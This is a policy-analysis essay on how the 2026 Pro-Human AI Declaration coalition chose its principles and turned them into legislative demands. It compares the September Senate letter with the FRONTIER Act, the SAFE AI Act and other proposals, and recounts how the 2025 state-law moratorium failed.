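Even the least popular position in the declaration had the support of 94% of attendees, so only five or six people opposed it. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme, was surprised by how quickly they agreed. The guests may have had more in common than they expected, but the declaration also leaves out several questions that would probably have divided them.

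### Who signed

The first organisations to sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon signed as an individual, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. By 5 December, the declaration's website listed 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

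These totals are a poor measure of strength. In April, the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations included a travel agency and a photographer's business, and several names appeared twice. A legislator will care much more about the teachers' union, which has members in every district.

The institute also mistakenly told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed the declaration. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge had to publish a correction. A coalition should take care to avoid this kind of mistake. The federation's unions have not settled on one position on AI, so a member union could have disowned the declaration on the day it appeared.

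Attending the meeting didn't commit an organisation to signing. The conference page for the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists staff from the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, but neither organisation was on the April list of signatories. Their staff may have liked the text but lacked the authority to sign for their employers.

### What a signature commits people to

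The published text has 33 principles. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gave 34, probably because the conference page printed one principle twice, the one requiring companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) "agree with the spirit" of its principles but do not endorse them word for word. This clause spares the drafters much negotiation. If 50 organisations could each veto any principle, and each had an independent 2% chance of rejecting it, only about 12 of the 33 principles would survive on average.

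The drawback is that no signatory is bound to any particular principle. One principle, "No Superintelligence Race", would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has signed the declaration. Yet *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes him as leading the company into that race while wanting the result to serve humanity. He may believe that his work respects the spirit of the principle, or he may have signed because he supports the other 32. A senator who sees his name on the list can't tell which, and the coalition can't accuse him of breaking his word.

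Only the institute signed the preamble, which contrasts a "race to replace" people with a better path, on which controllable tools strengthen families, protect liberty and help create "unprecedented health and prosperity". Signing alone let the institute attack people who want to alter or replace humanity without consulting other signatories, such as an actors' union. But the preamble also contains the declaration's fullest account of what AI should do for people. The other signatories accept that account only indirectly, by agreeing that the principles help guide people along the better path. A coalition that wanted a shared goal would put this account in the text that everyone signs.

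Project Liberty Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to control their own data, signed with a written reservation. It strongly supported the vision but thought some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they became policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also attached a statement of its own. A reservation keeps a partner that might otherwise refuse to sign, and it lets the other signatories see where to expect disagreement. Project Liberty's would have been more useful if it had named the principles concerned, since it could refer to criminal penalties for executives, time limits for lawsuits or something else. A state that joins a treaty with a reservation normally identifies the article and explains how it will depart from it.

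Members of the public can sign something much shorter. *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), a petition for which the campaigning group Ekō hopes to get a million signatures, asks them to support only the five headings. People can read these in ten seconds, but someone who signs "Keep Humans in Charge" has not endorsed prison for executives or a ban on superintelligence, so the coalition shouldn't count them as supporting either.

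### Which principles would decide a vote

A principle is useful in legislative work if signatories can use it to decide how to respond to a provision that lawmakers might propose. By this test, 14 of the 33 principles would settle at least one likely question. Ten more suggest an answer but depend on a word or standard that the text leaves undefined, and the other nine would settle very little by themselves. Another reader might classify two or three principles differently.

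| Heading | Would decide a likely question | Depends on an undefined term | Would decide little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight | Meaningful Human Control; Capability Honesty | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No Corporate Welfare | Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; Genuine Value Creation; Avoid Societal Lock-In |
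| Protecting the human experience | Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity | Child Protection; Right to Grow; No Behavioral Addiction | Defense of Family and Community Bonds |
| Human agency and liberty | No AI Personhood; Data Rights and Privacy | Psychological Privacy | Trustworthiness; Liberty; Avoiding Enfeeblement |
| Responsibility of AI companies | No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability; AI Loyalty | Independent Safety Standards; No Regulatory Capture; Failure Transparency | None |

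The off-switch principle requires powerful systems to have a mechanism that lets human operators shut them down promptly. A signatory would therefore have to oppose a bill that exempted such systems from this requirement. The principle doesn't settle the dispute in Congress over who should control the switch, since "human operators" could mean the company's staff. But another principle calls for independent overseers with real authority to prohibit and override highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control. Together, these principles favour a switch that the government can also use.

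Under the principle on personal liability, executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. New York's RAISE Act imposes only fines, and only on companies, so a signatory would have reason to ask for more. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether to require that an executive knew of the danger or whether carelessness is enough.

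"Genuine Value Creation" asks developers to put real problems and authentic value first. This principle could not settle a dispute between the maker of a companion chatbot, who would say that loneliness is a real problem, and critics, who would say that the chatbot's comfort is not authentic.

Of the six principles on concentrated power, only the one against government bailouts and exemptions from oversight is specific enough to settle how a legislator should vote. This is surprising because populists on the left and right both distrust powerful companies. The signatories agree that AI monopolies "must be avoided", but their statement doesn't mention breaking up companies, blocking mergers or opening data centres to competitors.

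Even a concrete principle may be narrower than it seems. The declaration's prohibition on superintelligence ends when its two conditions are met, whereas the bill Senator Sanders announced in September would make the ban permanent. A signatory could therefore oppose the bill without contradicting the declaration. The declaration also doesn't define superintelligence or specify how many scientists make a broad consensus.

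### How each group's concern fares

The declaration covers some concerns in detail and barely touches others:

| Concern | What the principles ask for | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Children | No exploitation through emotional attachment, no addictive design, tests of chatbots for suicide risk | How a company learns a user's age |
| Catastrophic risk | A conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches, review before development | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, agreements with other countries |
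| Deepfakes | Labels on content that people could mistake for human work | Consent, and removal of the image |
| Jobs | Shared prosperity, and democratic support for major changes to work | Layoffs, retraining and bargaining |
| Artists | Power over personal data, including data in training sets | Consent and payment for creative work |
| Discrimination | Nothing specific | Tests for bias, and a right to appeal |

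A label on a fake nude would do little to help the schoolgirl it shows, who wants the picture removed. The principle on personal data might let her demand that a company delete her photographs from its system, though it doesn't clearly cover copies on other websites. According to Richardson, participants did discuss deepfakes, but as a threat to free will, trust and democracy. If they were thinking mainly of voters deceived by a fake speech, labelling was a natural remedy. SAG-AFTRA signed even though no principle requires a performer's consent to a digital copy.

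Discrimination is the most striking gap. Richardson records that participants discussed algorithms that affect employment and lending, but no principle mentions bias or unequal treatment. A civil rights group could sign the declaration and later find that nothing in it supports the group's main demand. The text also leaves out some of what participants agreed on about weapons. Allen recalled a consensus that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons, but the only weapons the principles mention are weapons of mass destruction.

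The declaration doesn't mention age checks, open models, data centres or whether a federal law should override state laws, all subjects on which likely signatories disagree. None of the participants' accounts explains whether the drafters left these out on purpose, but including them would probably have put off some signatories. The declaration also omits whistleblower protection and skilled staff for the agencies that would enforce the rules. Both would help several partners and hardly threaten any, so the drafters could probably have included them without losing many signatures.

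### Principles that could conflict

Some of the principles would conflict in a bill. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a counselling chatbot that her father hits her. Under the AI Loyalty principle, a system that does a therapist's work must meet a therapist's duties, including mandated reporting, so the company would have to alert the authorities. But under the data rights principle, she should control her personal data, including the right to delete it. Human therapists face the same conflict, and the law settles it with exceptions to confidentiality. Drafters could copy those exceptions for chatbots.

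The same chatbot would raise a problem about psychological privacy. Companies may not "exploit" data about users' mental or emotional states, but a chatbot has to notice those states to avoid making a suicidal person worse. Most signatories would presumably allow this. A company might then keep the conversations, use them to train a more persuasive product, and call that safety research. A sentence allowing companies to use the data only to protect the user would make this excuse harder to make.

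The principle against monopolies is in tension with the demands for testing, outside review and personal criminal liability, because large companies can meet these demands more easily. A $5 million review would take 1% of yearly revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but half from one that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by exempting small companies, as California and New York do from most of their duties on frontier developers. But exemptions leave some risks unaddressed, since a small company's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large company's.

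Labelling could also conflict with the principle that AI must not curtail freedom of speech. A satirist who makes a realistic mock advertisement may feel that a label ruins the joke, and courts sometimes treat compulsory statements as a restriction on speech. The drafters could exempt obvious parody but would then have to decide which parodies qualify.

### One organisation's alternative

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises manipulative product design, signed the declaration and also wrote its own principles in *The AI Roadmap*. The roadmap has only seven, and it ties them to changes in norms, laws and product design. The center wants companies to build AI safely and openly, accept a duty of care to the public, design for human wellbeing and avoid automating away meaningful work. It also wants protection for rights and freedoms, international limits on AI, and a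 balance of power over the technology.

The center covers several issues better than the declaration does. It names nonconsensual imagery, sexual images of children, and people's control over their own likeness. It applies the duty of care to AI companies in general, while the declaration mentions that duty only for systems that take on professional roles, such as doctor or lawyer. It also complains that companies encourage employees to keep quiet about dangers, and argues that people deserve access to work and a living wage.

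The center could include a living wage because it needed nobody else's consent. Some of the conservatives in New Orleans might have refused to sign a text that mentioned one. But the center is vaguer about superintelligence than the declaration is. Its short text asks for limits on when and how companies build AI, but not for a ban. So a single author doesn't guarantee firmer principles. The Roadmap's main advantage is that each principle comes with specific steps, so a reader who is unsure what "balanced" power means can look at what the center wants done about it.

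A coalition could combine the two forms. All the partners would sign a page of principles, and smaller groups would sign annexes with steps on particular subjects. The actors' union and the Center for Humane Technology might sign an annex on likeness, while civil liberties groups did not.

### Criticisms and replies

Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House have attacked the Future of Life Institute's work in general as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and let China catch up, according to Dawn. This criticism is weak against most of the 33 principles, since requiring labels on chatbots, for example, would not decide who leads in AI. It is stronger against the ban on superintelligence, because a ban in one country would not stop companies elsewhere. The declaration has no principle on international agreement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a global agreement on AI, but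 the other signatories did not endorse that campaign by signing the declaration.

Critics could also say that the coalition is one organisation's creation. The institute chose the guests, wrote the preamble and planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". Leicht has warned that politicians discount movements they can trace to AI safety donors. Weingarten replies that her union had already written "common sense guardrails" for schools and found that the institute had been doing similar work in parallel. Allen told the meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement, only inspire one. Weingarten's answer is more convincing because she cites work her union did independently. The best evidence of the coalition's independence would be partners who keep using the principles in campaigns that the institute neither runs nor pays for.

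The guests also did not represent the public, as Javorsky acknowledged. She responded by testing the principles in the institute's February poll. That was sensible, but the poll came about three weeks after the meeting had ratified the text. By then, changing the wording would have meant going back to everyone who had approved it.

Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America told Nguyen that he could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from left or right. That was plausible in March, but the lack of opposition is partly a weakness, because legislators can praise "Shared Prosperity" and still vote however they like. That would be harder with criminal liability for executives, so opposition to that principle would at least show that it threatens someone's interests.

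The text also includes little about AI's benefits, although people at the meeting gave plenty of examples. Aguirre spoke of AI speeding up drug development, cancer treatment and education. Others praised AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. None of these examples appear in the principles, where the closest equivalent is "Genuine Value Creation." The drafters could have written that public money for AI should go first to medicine and education. That would have given the signatories something to ask for as well as things to stop, and it would have shown whether they agreed on that priority.

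Weingarten described the declaration as a place to start, a mission statement for political opponents who want to jointly press lawmakers. It has worked reasonably well for that purpose. The institute built its September assembly in Washington on the declaration and drew more than 650 people. The declaration is a much weaker guide to what the partners should accept in a bill, because they never said which principles they would insist on.

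### A drafting checklist

- **Authority.** Find out who can sign for each organisation and how long its board or members will need. Publish the exact name of the body that signed.
- **Agenda.** Let every partner add a question before the first meeting. Keep a list of the subjects that people raise and the text omits, and ask the partners most affected whether they accept each omission.
- **Goal.** Put one sentence about what AI should do for people in the part that everyone signs, with at least one concrete benefit.
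- **Decisions.** For each principle, write down a realistic provision that it would oblige the partners to oppose. If nobody can think of one, move the principle to the preamble or delete it.
- **Conflicts.** Look for pairs of principles that would clash in the same case, and add a phrase that settles which gives way.
- **Commitment.** State whether signatories accept every principle or only the general aim. Number the principles, and ask for reservations by number with a reason.
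- **Eligibility.** Decide whether AI companies and their executives may sign, and what they would have to stop doing first.
- **Testing.** Show the draft to the public, to the people most at risk and to a hostile lawyer while it is still easy to change.
- **Revision.** Date each version and set a day to review it, perhaps a year later or after the next election.

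## Turning the statement into demands for a bill

Lawmakers vote on provisions, so a coalition that has agreed on principles still has to turn them into demands, which are specific provisions it asks lawmakers to put into a bill. Each demand should specify who has to do what, by when, who checks, and what happens to anyone who doesn't comply. "AI companies should answer to independent overseers" specifies none of this. A legislative aide could more easily use "every AI company with over $500 million in yearly revenue must hire a federally licensed auditor each year, publish the audit, and pay up to $1 million for each day it is late".

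### Choosing and ranking demands

Advocates could easily draw a hundred such demands from the 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but a senator's staff will probably remember three or four. Provisions that serve several partners, such as liability, pre-release testing and audits, are the obvious place to start.

But a demand can have wide support without anyone caring much about it. Suppose three partners each divide 100 points among four demands, according to how much they want them:

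| Demand | Children's charity | Catastrophic-risk group | Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on every new model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Notice before automation layoffs | 5 | 10 | 60 | 75 |
| Audits of frontier models | 5 | 60 | 5 | 70 |
| Design rules for children's chatbots | 60 | 0 | 5 | 65 |

The public report gets the most points in total, but each partner gives twice as many to its own first choice. A committee chair could drop the report with little resistance. A chair who passed only the report would give each partner 30 points, perhaps enough to make them stop campaigning. The partners would do better to demand all three first choices, worth 70 points to each of them, and treat the report as something they can trade away. So it helps to record both how many points a demand gets and who would campaign for it alone.

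The partners then have to decide which demands are minimum conditions, meaning they would oppose a bill that left any of them out. Each extra condition makes an acceptable bill less likely. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being included, one bill in eight would meet three conditions and one in 64 would meet six.

Lawmakers also have to believe that the coalition would oppose a bill that fell short. Each partner's willingness to do so depends on what it would be left with if Congress passed nothing. California and New York would keep their laws on frontier developers, and states could go on writing chatbot laws. A children's charity might be content with that for another year, but a group that expects dangerous models within two years would not, because neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to withhold a dangerous model. Each partner should therefore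 write down in advance what it would do about a bill that met two out of three conditions.

The coalition also needs people who can negotiate for it, because amendments can arrive the night before a committee votes, too late for 20 organisations to consult their boards. It could appoint two negotiators from different camps and let them trade away anything except the minimum conditions. They would have to consult every partner before conceding any of those. The partners also need a way to decide whether a reworded provision still satisfies a condition, because a clever opponent will usually offer new wording instead of refusing.

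### A campaign with one demand

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines avoided most of this work. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, started it in October 1992 to get governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and trading antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. They also asked for money to clear mines and help survivors, but people mostly remembered the ban. Surgeons, veterans and aid workers could all support a ban without discussing much else, and more than 1,000 organisations eventually joined the campaign.

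In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a treaty banning landmines. When they negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The demand was simply to ban the mines, so any exception would clearly have broken it. The conference refused the request, and 122 governments signed the treaty in December.

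A few AI demands are nearly as simple, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes of children. The proposed ban on superintelligence has the same form, but no one has built superintelligence, so the ban's supporters have no victims to bring to a hearing. It would also be harder to enforce than a ban on mines, because inspectors can identify a mine more easily than a superintelligent system.

Most advocates in AI politics want companies to keep building useful systems under supervision. Supervision requires detailed rules on who inspects, how often, and with what access. The landmine campaign could also succeed without its strongest opponents. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, but it still changed how most other countries behaved. A Senate bill, however, usually needs 60 votes, so its supporters have to win over some opponents. A simple demand doesn't guarantee a lasting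 result, either. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

### What 20 organisations asked of the Senate

On 16 September 2026, the day after the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, is a good example of a short list. Its signatories include Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They set three minimum conditions for a federal law on advanced AI:

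1. The government, not the companies, sets safety standards that are mandatory and enforceable.
2. Independent auditors examine advanced models, and companies cannot opt out.
3. Federal rules are a floor, so states remain free to add stricter ones.

All three conditions concern who makes the rules and who checks them, so the signatories didn't have to agree on what AI is for. The first two develop ideas from the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and the third goes beyond it.

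The signatories also endorsed the letter's justification for its demands, that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Getting Consumer Reports and a family institute to sign that sentence was an achievement for the safety camp, whose central worry came last in the public's ranking. But no union or performers' organisation signed, and the demands do not cover layoffs or the use of people's likenesses.

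The letter names no negotiator, so a senator who wants to know whether a weaker audit would be acceptable has to ask each organisation, and may get different answers. The letter also doesn't commit the signatories to oppose a bill that falls short of its conditions, which it calls the minimum they "would expect".

### What the order asks of the child-safety groups

After the three conditions, the letter lists "additional child chatbot safety requirements" among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Common Sense Media therefore signed a letter in which its own issue is optional. If the Senate passed a bill that met all three conditions but ignored chatbots, Common Sense Media would have little basis for arguing that the bill fell below the letter's minimum.

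There are good reasons to accept that order. The letter is about a law on frontier models, and children's advocates already had bills that were further along. The Commerce Committee had also just prioritized child safety. Its chair, Senator Ted Cruz, cancelled a vote on AI safety before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, Stan reported. The committee then approved the Kids Online Safety Act. It was reasonable for AI safety advocates to ask for some attention too in September.

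The third condition seems to offer the child-safety groups the most, because states have written most of the chatbot laws. It was more useful against the Senate bill than against the summer's House proposals, which already spared many of those laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the June House draft would have left state rules on companion chatbots alone, and its July successor explicitly preserves laws protecting minors. Negotiators said the Senate bill would override state laws, and nobody outside the talks had seen its text. The condition also gave children's groups a public reason to resist any repeat of the White House's June offer to pair their bills with preemption.

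The child-safety groups could reasonably have asked for more in return. They could have asked for the audit to cover risks to minors as well as weapons and escape, so that the second condition served their goals too. They could also have asked the other signatories to promise to campaign for a chatbot bill next, and to set a date for it.

Whistleblower protection is on the same optional list, which is harder to understand because the letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for the Senate to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained in July, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that a House bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Perhaps the signatories wanted to limit their core demands to three, though few partners would have objected to a fourth.

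### The proposals compared

Lawmakers and one AI company's chief executive put forward five main proposals on frontier models between June and November. The table compares them with the letter's conditions:

| Proposal | Binding standards set by government | Mandatory independent audits | States free to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | Partly: the duties bind, but developers write their own safety frameworks | Partly: auditing standards, which the sponsors revised in July | No, for laws on developing models, for three years |
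| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | Partly: an official sets minimum requirements for the frameworks | Yes, yearly for large developers | No on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits; yes on protecting minors |
| Senate Commerce talks, September | Partly: a duty of care, and a power to block models | Undecided: senators disagreed about who should run the tests | No |
| SAFE AI Act, House outline, November | Mostly: federal safety requirements with civil penalties | Probably: outside checks on developers' work | Yes |
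| Dario Amodei's outline, November | Mostly: required risk assessments, and a power to block risky training | Yes: outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies | Unclear |

**State laws.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported objections from two groups that later signed the September letter. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophic risk but wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter",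 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The June draft would have overridden more than frontier-safety laws. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, which could help artists find out whether a company used their work. It also lists part of a law that makes large AI companies watermark generated images, audio and video, so actors and campaigners against deepfakes had a good deal to lose.

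The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks of comments, according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. Its limits on the states cover reporting, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and target laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The two California laws that artists feared losing appear to be safe. The demand to "keep the states free" therefore protected artists in June, but by September it mainly protected the safety camp. A coalition should redo its ranking whenever the text changes, because a partner's stake in a demand may have disappeared or grown.

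Advocates can combine praise with a firm condition, as the Institute for Law & AI did. Its commentary called the June draft the best federal framework so far, said that Congress should not pass it as written, and named the changes that would make a similar bill "an excellent first step". Sponsors can act on criticism like this. They did narrow the preemption, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell which critic persuaded them.

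**Standards.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would write its own safety framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for its contents. The official would have 180 days to write those requirements, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. Outside such an emergency, the developer would apparently still decide what to release.

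Whether this meets the letter's first condition depends on how demanding the requirements are. "Every framework must discuss cyberattacks" and "no company may release a model that can take down a power grid" are both mandatory standards set by government, but the second is stricter. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends keeping technical detail out of the statute because AI and the best precautions change quickly. That is a fair point about statutes, but the signatories could still ask the Under Secretary to set firm limits in regulations, which are easier to update.

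The Senate talks raised a similar question. Cruz, Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed giving developers a duty of care to prevent catastrophes, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. Each company would still choose its own steps. Two days before the letter, Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) reported that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the industry would end up policing itself. The letter's phrase "the government, not AI companies" reads like a reply to those talks.

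**Audits.** The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess their precautions continuously. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient. The sponsors are evidently aware of this risk, because the bill calls for a yearly report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government do the checking at first, since there is no private market for it yet, and gradually hand the work over to approved firms. The September letter doesn't specify who should do the checking. Its word "independent" could mean a public inspector or a firm paid by the developer, and the signatories may not all read it the same way.

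### An outline from inside the industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but besides the measures in the table, he would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to examine a system before it starts improving its successors. The September letter doesn't include a similar measure.

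A coalition is in an awkward position when a company's chief executive asks for a restriction that the coalition's minimum leaves out. The coalition may have set the minimum too low, or its partners may not have discussed the idea. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, since Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small rival can, but the waiting period would also slow Anthropic. Advocates can support the provision without vouching for Amodei's motives, provided they compare his outline with their conditions as strictly as they would a senator's. They could start by asking him about state laws.

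### Where the proposals stood in early December

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement and said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress. The letter may have hardened some Democrats' positions, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns the week before it appeared.

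The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill started with five cosponsors.

The SAFE AI Act is the congressional proposal closest to the letter. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published its outline on 19 November. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to write its own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can defend the third condition as a matter of states' rights. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Five days later, Beyer's office promoted it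 as the first bill to directly address "pacing" and AI systems that improve themselves, the subject of Amodei's waiting period.

Bills that have not passed by January will lapse, and Cruz will lose the Commerce chair to a Democrat, most likely Cantwell. The coalition will then have to present its conditions to different people, but it will have a better chance of getting its allies to write the first draft, which is usually easier than amending someone else's.

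### Signs that the translation has failed

A demand that no signatory would defend alone is a warning sign. A coalition can check for this by asking each partner which demands it would take to a senator on its own. The September letter does fairly well on this test. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the letter existed, and Common Sense Media had campaigned for audits in California. If no partner claims a demand, the coalition probably included it because it offended no one, and lawmakers will soon discover that they can drop it.

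A demand that every bill already meets is also suspect. Asking Congress to preserve state laws that protect minors would have changed little in the FRONTIER Act, which already did so. The demand might still be worth including to guard against later amendments, but a coalition shouldn't count it as a concession.

A bill can meet the wording of a demand but miss its purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed federal framework in which a government centre must evaluate every frontier model before release. But the centre cannot block a release, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and the centre can evaluate two at a time, taking six weeks for each. It would finish about 17 of the 20 evaluations that year, and the other three models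 could be released with incomplete evaluations, even though the framework makes evaluation mandatory. To prevent this, a coalition would have to demand enough staff for the centre and a rule that an unfinished evaluation delays the release.

Thresholds can cause a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act requires frameworks and audits only from developers with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending. An independent laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model, used it only internally and sold nothing would not need a framework or an audit, although it would still have to report serious incidents. The September letter calls for independent evaluation of "AI development" as well as of models, so its signatories should object to that exemption.

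The FRONTIER Act also contains a test that the signatories are poorly prepared to argue about. Its verifiers must judge whether a developer's precautions are acceptable, which the official summary defines as enough to "ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". A model might have a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people, or 100 expected deaths, while its developer predicts that it will speed up a drug that saves 200 lives. Under a literal reading of the test, that model would pass. Most of the signatories would presumably be appalled, but they have no shared answer because their letter doesn't cover benefits. They would need to agree on which benefits count, who has to receive them, and what chance of mass death is too high for any benefit to justify.

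## When one partner is offered a separate deal

Agreed minimum conditions are hardest to uphold when someone offers a single partner the law it has wanted for years. The other partners would bear most of the harm from such a deal, so that partner has to choose between its own cause and its allies. American advocates faced such an offer in the summer of 2025, during the fight over a moratorium on state AI laws.

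### How the moratorium failed in 2025

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, and House Republicans put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz changed it so that states that kept regulating AI would lose access to extra federal broadband funding. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a single set.

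Almost every group that wanted AI rules stood to lose a state law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wanted to keep Tennessee's AI laws. Senator Cantwell warned about losing laws on civil rights and on sexual images of children. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) lists the Heritage Foundation, child safety groups, technology watchdogs and even some technology companies among the opponents. The legal blog Inside Privacy adds 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states.

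On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that could have divided these opponents. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought this would make Cruz more likely to advance KOSA, her bill on children's online safety. Children's groups and performers would have kept their state laws, while people who wanted state rules on frontier models or biased hiring software would have had to wait five years.

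But the exemptions were weaker than they looked. Axios (2025) reported that states would have had to prove that an exempted law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law that makes a chatbot company check every user's age is a burden, and the company could have argued in court that it was undue. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, published an analysis of the wording that night, and on Monday several advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate's leaders. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy & Technology also expected a great deal of litigation.

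Right-wing populists spent Monday making phone calls against the compromise. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen describes how Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's programme to attack it. Davis claimed that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times. He also urged the President's staff to keep Trump from publicly endorsing the deal, and Trump did not endorse it.

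Blackburn withdrew at about eight that evening. An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. They needed four Republicans to join the 47 Democrats, and they had Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Susan Collins and Blackburn. Most other Republicans then saw no reason to defend a lost cause, and even Cruz voted for the amendment. It passed 99 to 1 around four in the morning.

People still disagree about who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staff told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis did, but her office disputes that Bannon persuaded her. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Blackburn said in her statement that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". That objection fits the legal analysis better than the phone calls, though many calls can make a senator read an analysis more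 carefully.

If Blackburn backed out of the deal because of its wording, the opponents stayed together largely because their adversary's offer was badly drafted. She had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted laws protecting children and artists, and she withdrew when she learned that this one might not exempt them. According to Transformer, a moratorium only on laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. That is plausible, since without Blackburn the opponents would have had 50 votes, one short of a majority.

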